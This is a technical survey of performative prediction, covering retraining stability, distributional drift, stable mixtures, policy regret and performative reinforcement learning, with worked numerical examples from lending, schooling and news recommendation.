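A learner whose steps shrink towards zero will eventually fall behind if the stable model keeps moving. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) let the distribution depend on both the deployed model and time. If outside drift moves the data by at most ν per round, the stable model moves by at most βν/(μ − εβ), so feedback can amplify the outside drift.

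Let Δ bound the stable model's movement per round, and let σ² bound the variance of the gradient noise. For a constant step size that is not too large, the average squared tracking error is at most a fixed multiple of

(1 − η(μ − εβ))ᵗ × (initial squared error) + ησ²/(μ − εβ) + (Δ/(η(μ − εβ)))².

The first term is what remains of the initial error, the second comes from sampling noise, and the third comes from drift. A larger step reduces the first and third terms but increases the second, because the model then reacts more to the noise in each record.

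In the straight-line loop, let y = a + bθ plus independent noise of variance 1, with b = 0.5, and let a rise by 0.005 each round. The stable model a/(1 − b) then rises by 0.01 each round. If a learner with step size η receives one record per round, it eventually trails the stable model by an average of 0.01/(0.5η).

| Step size η | Rounds to halve the initial error | Average lag | Squared lag | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
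|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1.020 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.571 | 0.573 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1.333 | 1.334 |

At η = 0.02 the model is smooth but lags far behind, and at η = 1 it copies the last record. The best step is about 0.09. Minimising the noise and drift terms in Cutler and colleagues' bound gives η = (2Δ²/((μ − εβ)σ²))^(1/3), or about 0.07 here, and the resulting error is only 5% higher than at the best step. Without feedback, the same outside drift would cause a lag of 0.05 at η = 0.1. With feedback of b = 0.5, the lag is four times as large because the stable model moves twice as fast and the learner corrects its errors half as fast.

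A learner that starts far from the stable model can begin with a large step size and reduce it in stages towards the best value. Cutler and colleagues show that, when drift is small compared with noise, this reaches the same order of accuracy sooner than using the final step size from the start. They also prove bounds that hold with high probability, which matter to a lender that gets only one run and can't rely on an average over many.

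Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, assume less about the noise. Their gradient errors may be biased, dependent on one another and prone to extreme values. For small steps, their long-run bound on the distance from the stable model works out as

Δ/(η(μ − εβ)) + ξ/(μ − εβ),

where ξ bounds the average size of a gradient error. Here a smaller step does nothing to reduce the noise term, because errors that all point the same way never cancel. The learner needs better gradients instead, for instance from larger batches.

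They simulated an operator buying electricity for a fleet of vehicles at ten charging stations, where the price rises with the amount requested. They used real Californian price data, in five-minute steps, to set the strength of that response over 100 rounds, but the rule by which demand affects price is an assumption. The bound followed the shape of the actual error, though more loosely when the operator estimated gradients from one or ten samples than when it knew them exactly.

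Neither paper combines outside drift with a population that remembers. The straight-line loop suggests that the combination is harder than either part alone. If only a tenth of the population responds each round, both to the model and to outside conditions, the average lag in the example above rises from 0.20 to 0.38 at η = 0.1. At η = 1 it rises from 0.02 to 0.20, so no step size up to 1 removes the delay that memory adds. The lag is measured relative to the stable model for a fully adapted population, and part of it arises because the population itself is behind.

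### When only part of the data responds

Some borrowers study a lender's rule, while others never look at it but change with the economy. Lee and Zrnic, in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the records in round t as a mixture:

D(t, θ) = (1 − α(t))D(θ) + α(t)P(t).

In round t, a share 1 − α(t) of the data responds to the model, and the remaining share α(t) comes from a distribution P(t) that the model cannot affect. Each round has its own stable model. *Stability regret* is the sum over T rounds of the deployed model's loss minus the loss of that round's stable model, with each model evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

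Full retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − α(t))εβ/μ. Let κ be the largest value this factor takes, and suppose it is below 1. The stable model then moves before the next round, which adds to the distance. A movement of one unit contributes at most 1 + κ + κ² + …, or 1/(1 − κ), over all later rounds. Hence

stability regret ≤ L/(1 − κ) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable models),

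where L bounds how fast a model's loss on its own data changes with the model. If the total movement stays finite, so does the bound. If the stable model moves steadily, the bound grows in proportion to T, and the average excess loss need not disappear.

A larger outside share weakens the feedback but usually exposes the learner to more outside drift. In the straight-line loop, let the responding group's average be a + bθ and the outside group's average be p. The table shows the factor for each retraining and how far the stable model moves when p rises by one unit.

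| Feedback b | Outside share α | Retraining factor | Movement of stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 |

With b = 1.2, a loop that would diverge on its own converges when a quarter of the data comes from outside, but it is still close enough to instability to magnify outside drift two and a half times. Raising the outside share to a half halves the resulting movement, whereas at b = 0.5 the same change increases it. Lee and Zrnic also show that changes in the share itself can move the stable model, by an amount that depends on how different the two groups are.

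Simulations of these effects used data on credit-card defaults, with the feature distribution fitted to 1,500 records and an assumed linear response to the model. When the outside group's average changed at random each round, regret was lower if the group's share of the data faded quickly. When the average stayed fixed, regret was lower if that share stayed large, and lowest if all of the data came from outside.

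The theory favours lazy over greedy deployment here. The lazy bound grows with the total movement of the stable models, plus a sampling term that shrinks as batches get larger. The greedy bound guarantees vanishing average regret only if the movement per round falls faster than 1/t. Lee and Zrnic don't know whether this gap is fundamental. The lag formula suggests that the step size is one cause, because their greedy learner uses steps proportional to 1/t. If the stable model moves by t⁻ᶜ in round t, such a learner lags by roughly t¹⁻ᶜ, and the lags add up to about T²⁻ᶜ. This total matches their bound for c between 1 and 1.5. With a constant step, the learner would not adapt more and more slowly, though some noise would remain.

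The comparison also makes lazy deployment look better than it should, because in the model the outside distribution stays fixed while the learner collects a batch, however large the batch is. If the economy changes with calendar time and records arrive at a constant rate, a learner that waits for ever larger batches faces more drift between releases.

A learner with low stability regret can still have high loss, because a stable model can be the worst one available, as in Miller and colleagues' example. The paper separately bounds regret against the moving optimum for algorithms that test how the population responds. Another limitation is that the responding group in the mixture always responds in the same way. If a recession made applicants more eager to game the rule, D(θ) itself would change, which Cutler and colleagues' framework allows but this mixture does not.

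### Telling caused drift from outside drift

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift caused by a deployed model "performative drift" and contrasts it with external changes such as an ageing population. Performative drift can change the features people have, or the relation between those features and the outcome. External changes can affect either one too, so the type of shift doesn't reveal its cause.

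Retraining records alone may not show whether outcomes are changing because of the model or on their own. Suppose a lender deploys the models 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and sees average outcomes of 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. The runaway loop with a = 1 and b = 1.2 fits these numbers, but so does a world with no feedback in which outcomes are rising on their own. In the first case, freezing the model at 3.64 would hold the outcome at 5.37. In the second, the outcome could keep rising and leave the frozen model further behind each round. Hardt's method of finding b from three successive models works only because it assumes that a stays constant.

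If the feedback is weak enough, a learner that only wants to follow the stable model can retrain without settling the question. The question matters more when the learner chooses a step size, considers pausing retraining or looks for the optimal model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the example of a seller that raises its price because current demand seems to justify it, and ignores the sales it will lose as a result.

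When a population has memory, outcomes that keep moving under a frozen model could reflect outside drift or people who are still adapting. Comparing two models at the same time is more informative than freezing one. One of Lee and Zrnic's algorithms for seeking the optimum deploys slightly different models on two halves of the population. In the straight-line loop, subtracting one half's average outcome from the other's cancels any outside change common to both halves and leaves b times the difference between the models.

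With models 0.2 apart and b = 0.5, the average outcomes differ by 0.1. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 5,000 people, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, small enough to detect the effect clearly. In a partly responsive population, the same test measures (1 − α)b, the factor that governs retraining.

The halves must not influence each other, which is hard to ensure if applicants share advice or compete for the same houses. The test must also last long enough for people to respond. If a tenth of each half responds per round, the first round reveals only a tenth of the feedback, and the lender must keep both models in place for 22 rounds to see nine-tenths of it.

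## Can retraining be stable however the population reacts?

Most guarantees so far don't apply when decisions depend on a cutoff, because the population's response can then change abruptly. A learner can still reach a form of stability if it accepts a mixture of models instead of a single one.

### Why a single stable model may be out of reach

The threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, in which retraining alternates forever, has no stable model. For a concrete version, suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating, θ, is at most ½. Students who get help graduate, and the rest drop out. The outcome z is therefore 1 (graduating) if θ is at most ½ and 0 (dropping out) otherwise, and the loss is (z − θ)².

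A stable model exists if the population's response has no jumps, the loss is curved and the models come from a bounded range, but finding one can be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/μ is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each can be recast as a search through a huge network of arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. You start at a point with no arrow in and have to find another point where a path starts or stops. One must exist, because the path from your starting point has to stop somewhere. But that path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem in the class is "complete" if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for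 the whole class. The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player gains by changing alone.

The problem can be hard even in simple cases with squared error and a straight-line response. These cases resemble the one-number loop but have many parameters, each limited to between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the learner could find a stable model just by solving linear equations. Because of them, it must also work out which parameters are at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. If the learner tolerates an error of 0.001, the problem is already hard at a factor εβ/μ of about 1.07. For factors in a narrow band even closer to 1, Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm, although plain retraining may fail there.

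They also prove that if a learner can only submit a model and see what retraining returns, the number of submissions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD.

### Mixing models

A learner that uses a mixture draws a model at random for each person, and the person reacts to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on all the resulting records combined. In the threshold example, the school can get close to a stable mixture by changing what it trains on. The table starts from θ = 0.

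| Training data | Successive models | Long-run average loss | Best single model's loss on the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outcome | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 … | 1 | 1/4 |
| Last two outcomes | 0, 1, ½, ½, 1, ½, ½, 1 … | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| All past outcomes | 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, 0.6, ½, 0.57 … | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A school that trains on the latest outcome is wrong by the maximum amount every round. A school that trains on all past outcomes predicts their average, which approaches ½. From the third round on, its models alternate between exactly ½ and slightly above ½, so the outcomes alternate between graduating and dropping out. Its average loss is 0.275 after 100 rounds and 0.253 after 1,000. This loss approaches ¼, the lowest that any single model can achieve on the outcomes it would produce.

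The mixture can't be replaced by its average, because a single model just above ½ would produce only dropouts, and retraining would move it straight to 0.

Khorsandi and colleagues had already shown that older data helps in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, though their aim was a single stable model. Under their measure of sensitivity, retraining on only the latest data converges if a contraction factor is below 1, and averaging the last two datasets raises that limit to about 1.155. They also prove that under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, no weighting of past datasets can reduce the worst-case factor below half of εβ/μ.

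They then simulated credit scoring with real records, assuming that rejected applicants redrew some of their features. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to it. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and lengthening the window further helped less and less. In the threshold example, a window of two datasets isn't enough, because the models settle into a cycle of three with twice the loss of full averaging.

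### Why low regret is enough

Retraining on all past records is one of many no-regret algorithms. Over T rounds, the regret is

R(T) = sum of ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − the lowest sum of ℓ(z(t); θ) that a single θ achieves,

and an algorithm has no regret if R(T)/T falls to zero. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner runs any such algorithm and then mixes its T models in equal shares, no single model beats the mixture by more than R(T)/T on average. The theorem assumes nothing about how the population responds.

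To see why, fix any rival model θ′. Let a(t) be the deployed model's loss minus the rival's loss on the record that actually arrived in round t. Let A(t) be the average of this difference over all the records that θ(t) could have produced. The mixture is stable if A(t) is small on average over the rounds, and

average of A(t) = average of a(t) + average of (A(t) − a(t)).

The first term on the right is at most R(T)/T, by the definition of regret. The second term is due to chance. The learner fixes θ(t) before the record is drawn from D(θ(t)), so A(t) − a(t) has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier. A running sum of such terms is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which have an expected value of zero even if each bet depends on the results so far.

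The proof needs no bound on sensitivity because it never compares the data from two different models, which is the step where earlier proofs needed one. It requires an algorithm that keeps regret low even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the record. Standard algorithms for convex losses can do this. In the rates below, g is the steepest slope of the loss and w is the width of the range of allowed models.

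| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on R(T)/T | Rounds for a bound of 0.01 if g = w = μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent, steps proportional to 1/√t | 1.5gw/√T | 22,500 |
| Convex with curvature μ | Gradient descent with steps 1/(μt), or retraining on all past records | g²(1 + ln T)/(2μT) | about 340 |

Neither bound depends on sensitivity, whereas Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' bound for greedy deployment grows without limit as εβ approaches μ. The second row doesn't apply to squared error on records with many features, because the loss on a single record isn't curved in every direction. The online Newton step, which also uses curvature information, still achieves a rate proportional to d(ln T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

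These rates hold on average over many possible runs, compared with one rival model fixed for all of them. In a single run, the luck term is not exactly zero, and the high-probability version of the theorem adds an error that shrinks only as 1/√T. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether single runs can match the faster rate.

### Getting there with few deployments

Each of those rounds deploys a new model. In their later work on reducing deployments, Farina and Perdomo start from a different proof that approximately stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a mixture and a challenger picks a single model to beat it. If the challenger chooses first, the other player can deploy the same model, and the challenger gains nothing. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play doesn't matter. The first player can therefore choose before the challenger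 and still find a mixture that no model beats by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

Their algorithm turns this into a search that repeatedly rules out challengers:

1. Deploy a model from the middle of the remaining range and collect a batch of records.
2. Use the average slope of the loss on that batch to rule out models that could not have done better on it.
3. Repeat until almost no model is left that could beat every deployed model on its own data.
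4. Compute weights for the deployed models so that no challenger beats the mixture by more than the chosen tolerance.

In the threshold example, the search starts at ½. The outcome is 1, so only higher models could have done better. The next model is ¾ and the outcome is 0, so only lower models could have done better. Each further deployment halves the range that remains. After seven deployments, the school can mix ½ and ½ + 1/128 in equal shares, and no single model beats this by more than 0.004. Retraining on all past outcomes takes about 770 rounds to get equally close.

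The number of deployments is proportional to d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerance, apart from slower-growing factors. For high accuracy, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The method saves deployments but not necessarily data, since each deployment must still collect enough records to estimate the slope.

When influence is weak enough that εβ/μ is at most 1, the learner can use a single model instead of continuing to randomise. Under the usual smoothness and curvature assumptions, the average of the mixture's models is stable to within the same tolerance. This holds even when εβ/μ is exactly 1, a case in which no earlier method worked from finite samples.

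The tolerance can't always be zero, because in the threshold example every mixture can be beaten by some small amount. Convexity matters more. If the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest far from the outcome, and the outcome copies the deployed model, then every mixture has a challenger that beats it by at least ¼. Neural network losses generally aren't convex in the weights, so these guarantees don't automatically extend to neural networks.

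### Several learners, long memories

The martingale argument applies almost unchanged when several learners share a population. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own records, the mixture of all T rounds is stable in the sense that no learner could have lowered its average loss by switching alone to one fixed model. This is true for any number of learners and any strength of influence. It is also true if the models never settle, or even move chaotically, because the guarantee concerns an average over all the rounds.

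The mixture has to draw every learner's model from the same round. Suppose one bank was strict whenever its rival was lenient. If each bank later drew separately from its own past models, both would sometimes be strict at once, which never happened during the run and isn't covered by the theorem. Independent competitors would therefore need a shared signal to reproduce the mixture.

Farina and Perdomo also let the data in round t depend in any way on all the models so far. The average loss still comes within R(T)/T of the best fixed model's loss on the same records. But this guarantee covers only a run that has already happened. If the population remembers past models, their order affected the data, so drawing from them at random next year could produce different data.

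The best fixed model can also be a poor standard when the data drift over time. If an outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the run, the best fixed prediction is ½, with an average squared error of about 0.083. A learner that copied the latest outcome would have almost no error, but a learner with an average error of 0.083 would still satisfy the guarantee. Lee and Zrnic's stability regret is a stricter standard because it compares the learner with a new stable model each round.

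### What a stable mixture can hide

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway, because the theorem assumes bounded losses. Suppose θ is restricted to between 0 and 10 in the runaway loop y = 1 + 1.2θ. Retraining on the latest data then raises θ to 10 within eight rounds, and it stays there only because it can't go higher. The model is stable because the outcome is 13 and 10 is the closest allowed prediction. But its squared error is 9, the largest of any allowed model, while a model of 0 would have had an error of 1.

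A stable model can also be accurate because it has pushed people to an extreme. Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate for a group and sets the interest rate accordingly. If the prediction is below 10%, loans are cheap and 2% of borrowers default. If it is between 10% and 50%, loans are more expensive and 30% default. If it is above 50%, loans are so expensive that 90% default. The loss is the squared error for each borrower.

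| Predicted default rate | Default rate it causes | Loss on its own records | Loss on the 90% model's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.864 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0.450 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

All three models are stable because each predicts exactly the default rate it causes. A lender that starts with a prediction of 60% moves to 90% and stays there with no regret. On the lender's records, the 2% model's loss appears almost ten times as large as the 90% model's. If the lender had used the 2% model from the start, its loss would have been less than a quarter as large, and far fewer people would have defaulted.

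Perdomo proves that the problem persists under a much stricter test of accuracy. A predictor can match outcomes on average in every subgroup one might check and still have the highest loss of any available predictor. For example, if a coin's chance of heads always equals the predicted chance, every prediction is correct, but predicting ½ gives the highest average squared error because it makes the outcome most uncertain.

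### Ordinary regret and policy regret

These failures arise because regret compares the learner with a rival on data the rival didn't cause. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified a similar problem in repeated games whose opponents react to past moves. Let f(t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action x(1), …, x(t) so far. Both measures start from the player's total loss and subtract the total for the best constant action y, but they calculate that second total differently:

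- *Ordinary regret* uses f(t) evaluated at x(1), …, x(t − 1), y. The opponent reacts to what the player really did, while the rival secretly plays y.
- *Policy regret* uses f(t) evaluated at y, …, y. The opponent reacts to y from the beginning.

A player can have low ordinary regret while making every action worse. If some action makes the opponent impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round, a player who keeps choosing it has almost no regret, because all the alternatives then have the same loss. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Ordinary regret holds fixed the opponent's reaction to past actions, and the regret in performative prediction also holds fixed the population's reaction to the current model.

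In the lending example, policy regret compares the losses in the third column of the table. Relative to the 2% model, it is 0.07 per round for the 90% model and 0.19 for the 30% model. These figures reveal the lender's mistake, but policy regret still measures only prediction error. If cheap loans were impossible, causing 90% of borrowers to default would give lower policy regret than causing 30% to default, because the 90% group is easier to predict.

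Low policy regret is also harder to achieve, and Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee it against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their opponent picks an action that the player has some probability p of choosing in the first round. If the player chooses it, every later loss is 1 whatever the player does. Otherwise, every loss is 0. Ordinary regret is always zero, but expected policy regret over T rounds is at least pT. A lender would have the same problem if a harsh first rule drove a group of applicants away for good.

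If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the player can hold each action for more than m rounds and learn from the average loss over that block. An algorithm whose ordinary regret over T rounds grows as √T then has policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average excess loss rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The method resembles delayed retraining, but the player has to learn from the losses of actions it tried, whereas retraining scores untried models on old records.

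*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines the converse, whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. For the regret used in performative prediction, the threshold example shows that it doesn't. If the school always predicts ½, every student gets help and graduates. Its loss is ¼, the lowest that any fixed model can achieve, so its policy regret is zero. But a prediction of 1 would have had no error on the school's records, so its ordinary regret isn't low. If the school retrained on those records, it would predict 1, the help would stop, and nobody would graduate. The stable mixture has nearly the same loss as always predicting ½, but half of its students drop out.

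## What happens when a policy changes the rules of its own environment?

A news recommender trained by reinforcement learning chooses stories to get clicks. Over time, its choices can also change what readers like and which stories lead them to others, so both its rewards and its transition probabilities depend on its policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models this by giving each policy π its own environment, with rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π. Another example in the paper is a self-driving car whose presence changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

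Stability, optimality and repeated retraining are defined as before, except that policies replace models and total discounted reward replaces loss. The framework assumes that the environment finishes reacting to each policy before the next retraining.

### A stable policy that earns less

The two kinds of policy can differ even with one state and two actions. In the paper's example, a policy plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a pays ½ − εθ and action b pays ½ + εθ, with ε below ¼. The average reward per step is

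θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ).

At θ = 0 both actions give a reward of ½, so always playing b is stable. For any positive θ, b gives a higher reward than a, and retraining moves the policy straight to always playing b. But the average reward is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8.

With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy yields a reward of 0.525 per step and the stable one yields 0.5. Under the optimal policy, action b has a reward of 0.55, so a learner that starts there and retrains stops playing action a. The environment then reacts, and the reward for b falls to 0.5. Playing action a is worthwhile because it raises the reward for b, but retraining ignores that effect.

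### Why changing transitions are harder than changing rewards

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a. These frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The policy's total reward is the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a), and dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy. An occupancy measure is achievable only if the visits to every state add up:

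visits to s = chance of starting in s + γ × (sum over all s′ and a of d(s′, a) × the chance that a leads from s′ to s).

Finding the best policy is now a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints.

Describing policies by their occupancy measures also makes it safe to average two solutions. Suppose two roads home are equally good. One optimal policy takes the coast road and makes the right turns there, but would make wrong turns on the mountain road. Another does the reverse. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a policy that often makes wrong turns on both roads. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that takes each road half the time and makes the right turns on both. Because averages of solutions are also solutions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a stable occupancy measure whenever the environment responds continuously,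 though retraining may still fail to reach it.

To make retraining converge, the paper subtracts a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared frequencies. Completing the square shows that retraining then picks the achievable occupancy measure closest to r/λ, the list of rewards divided by λ.

If only the rewards respond to the policy, this picture gives a short proof of convergence. Let ε_r bound how far the rewards move per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The achievable set stays fixed, and the target r/λ moves by at most ε_r/λ per unit. The closest point in a convex set never moves further than the target does, so retraining is a contraction whenever λ exceeds ε_r. This is Perdomo and colleagues' condition with β = 1 and μ = λ, and it does not depend on the number of states or the discount factor.

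When transitions also respond to the policy, the set of frequencies the learner can achieve changes. Suppose a reader starts out interested in a news site, stays interested with probability q after each story, and never comes back after losing interest. The discounted time the reader spends interested is 1/(1 − γq). At γ = 0.9, this is 5.3 steps if q is 0.9, but only 3.6 if the new policy lowers q to 0.8. A learner that planned for 5.3 steps can't achieve them under the new transitions its policy caused. A lender fitting a scoring rule doesn't have this problem, because it can choose from the same set of weights every quarter.

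### How the dual problem restores a contraction

Mandal and colleagues get around the moving set by working with the *dual problem*, which replaces the constraints with prices. Each state gets a price h(s), which acts much like the state's long-run value. If no frequency is pushed to zero, a case their derivation leaves out, the solution is

d(s, a) = [r(s, a) + γ × (average price of the next state) − h(s)] / λ.

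The policy therefore takes an action more often when its reward plus the expected value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state. The proof has four steps.

1. The prices can be any real numbers, whatever the transition probabilities are. A change in the environment alters the function to minimise but not the set to search.
2. This function is curved, so it has a single best set of prices.
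3. If two policies differ slightly, so do their environments and the slopes of the two dual functions. The slope argument used for repeated retraining then bounds the difference between the best prices.
4. The formula above converts prices back into frequencies. Its division by λ makes the new policies differ less than the old ones did.

Let S be the number of states, and let ε_p bound how far the transition probabilities move per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The theorem states that retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

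λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Doubling the number of states multiplies the reward term by 2.8 and the transition term by 5.7. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies both by 10,000. A longer horizon has such a large effect because a small change in transitions affects every later step.

The bound is also very loose. In the one-state example, only the rewards respond to the policy, and retraining converges exactly when λ exceeds ε_r. At γ = 0.9, the theorem requires a λ 240,000 times as large.

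Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't always make retraining converge. Mandal and colleagues conclude that for any given sensitivity, some λ is large enough to guarantee convergence, but their bound on the dual variables holds only for λ up to about the number of states times the number of actions. As a counterexample, suppose a policy chooses between two doors and then stays forever in the room it reaches, with the same reward everywhere. Each door can open onto nine rooms. The environment reacts so that the door the policy uses more always leads to the same room, while the other leads to one of its nine rooms at random. The penalty is lower when visits are spread widely, so retraining always shifts towards the less-used door. At γ = 0.9, with two interchangeable actions in each room, the policy ends up alternating between using a given door 12% and 88% of the time. Changing λ makes no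 difference because all rewards are equal. A steep but continuous switch in the environment has the same effect as a sudden one.

The paper's second theorem covers a learner that takes one gradient step per round and then moves to the nearest achievable occupancy measure. With the theorem's step size of 1/λ, the gradient step lands exactly on r/λ, so the update is the same as full retraining. Yet this theorem has a stricter condition than the first, requiring ε_p to be below roughly (1 − γ)⁴/(100γ³S), however large λ is.

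### What the penalty costs

The penalty is smallest when visits are spread evenly over all states and actions, so a large λ pushes the policy towards doing everything equally often. In the one-state example, retraining with the penalty gives

θ(t+1) = ½ − kθ(t), where k = ε(1 − γ)/λ,

with θ set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the straight-line loop again, with feedback strength −k. For ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9:

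| λ | k | Long-run θ | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 2 | alternates between 0 and ½ | 0.500 |
| 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

A weak penalty makes things worse here, because it causes retraining to oscillate instead of settling. When both actions give the same reward, the penalty pushes the policy to an even split. The even split then makes the reward for b higher, so retraining drops a again. A moderate penalty brings the policy close to the optimal θ of ¼, but only by luck, since the penalty contains no information about how the environment responds.

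In general, the stable policy of the penalised problem earns at most λ/(2(1 − γ)²) less than the best policy for the environment it produces. With λ set at the theorem's threshold, the possible loss is

6S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶.

This goes to zero as the policy's influence goes to zero. Mandal and colleagues prove that the gap to the performatively optimal policy also goes to zero.

For realistic amounts of influence, though, the guarantee is nearly useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when λ is below 2(1 − γ), or 0.2 at γ = 0.9. With 64 states and fixed transitions, the theorem allows a λ that small only if ε_r is below about two billionths. The closest-point argument gives a much better bound when transitions are fixed, because it only requires λ to be slightly above ε_r. At ε_r = 0.01, the policy then loses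 at most about 0.5 out of a possible 10. No comparable argument is available when transitions respond to the policy.

### A grid with reactive followers

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid where several agents steer one actor towards a goal. The learner proposes a direction for each move, and the other agents, called followers, can overrule it by majority. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 or −0.02 for an ordinary cell, and −0.5 for a hazard cell. A follower loses 0.05 for each intervention. Followers sometimes intervene needlessly or harmfully because each has a faulty map, in which every cell except the start and goal had a 30% chance of being redrawn at random.

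After each retraining, the followers calculate the value of each of their options under the learner's new policy. They then choose with a *softmax* rule, which makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of a parameter times the option's value. If one of two options is worth 0.05 more than the other, followers choose it 62% of the time when the parameter is 10, but over 99.99% of the time when it is 200. At 200, a tiny change in the learner's policy can therefore reverse what the followers do.

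The experiments used γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds. With λ = 1 and a softmax parameter of 200, retraining failed to converge. With the softmax parameter at 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. A learner taking gradient steps converged when its step size was at most about 1/λ and diverged when the step was much larger. It converged fastest with a step size near 1/λ, where the gradient step coincides with full retraining.

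The main plots show how much the policy changes from one round to the next. This is a weak test for a learner taking small steps, because its policy changes little even when it is far from stable. For gradient steps, the paper therefore also measured how far each policy fell short of the best one for the current environment, and found a similar pattern. These results support the theory's qualitative predictions but provide little evidence about its constants or how sharply real people would respond.

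### Learning from the policy's own records

So far the learner has known the new environment exactly. In practice it has only records of what happened under the policy it deployed. A lender that keeps applicants' features and repayments can score any rule on those records. But a recommender that never showed a certain kind of story has no data on how readers would have reacted to it. In the one-state example, a learner that always plays action b gets no records of the reward for action a.

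Each retraining is therefore an *offline* reinforcement learning problem, which means learning a policy from a fixed log that another policy produced. Mandal and colleagues make an overlap assumption that the best policy for the new environment visits each state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does, so the deployed policy can skip a pair only if the best policy would skip it too.

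The learner then solves a two-player game built from the logged data. One player chooses frequencies to maximise the penalised reward, and the other chooses multipliers that penalise inconsistent frequencies. The game weights each logged step by the ratio of its frequency under the candidate policy to its frequency under the deployed policy.

The number of records the theorem requires in each round grows as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted distance from the stable policy, so halving that distance takes 16 times as many records. The requirement falls as the environment becomes more reactive, because the theorem uses a larger penalty weight λ when sensitivity is higher, and a heavily penalised policy depends less on the data.

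In the grid, recording more journeys brought the policy closer to the stable one. With 500 or 1,000 journeys per round, solving the game directly worked better than first estimating the rewards and transitions and then optimising.

### Large state spaces

Conditions that grow with the number of states are useless for a recommender whose state is a reader's entire history. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state and action by D features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them, so deploying a policy changes only the coefficients. The penalty applies to the average features the policy produces instead of to its visit frequencies.

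The penalty is the same for any two occupancy measures with the same features, so it lacks the curvature the earlier proof relied on. Mandal and Radanović instead bound each round's error by the errors of the previous two rounds. For an ordinary list of states, their result reduces the required λ by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³. Like the theorem on gradient steps, it also limits how sensitive the transitions can be, whatever λ is. The number of records it needs depends on D, not the number of states.

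However, the proof assumes that when two occupancy measures differ, their features differ by at least a fixed proportion of that difference. With A actions, a policy can vary in A − 1 independent ways in every state it can reach, and the features must capture all of them. If all S states are reachable, that requires at least S(A − 1) features. With two actions, this is one feature per state, which removes much of the benefit of using features. Without the assumption, the paper notes, retraining may converge to a different occupancy measure that has the same features as the stable one.

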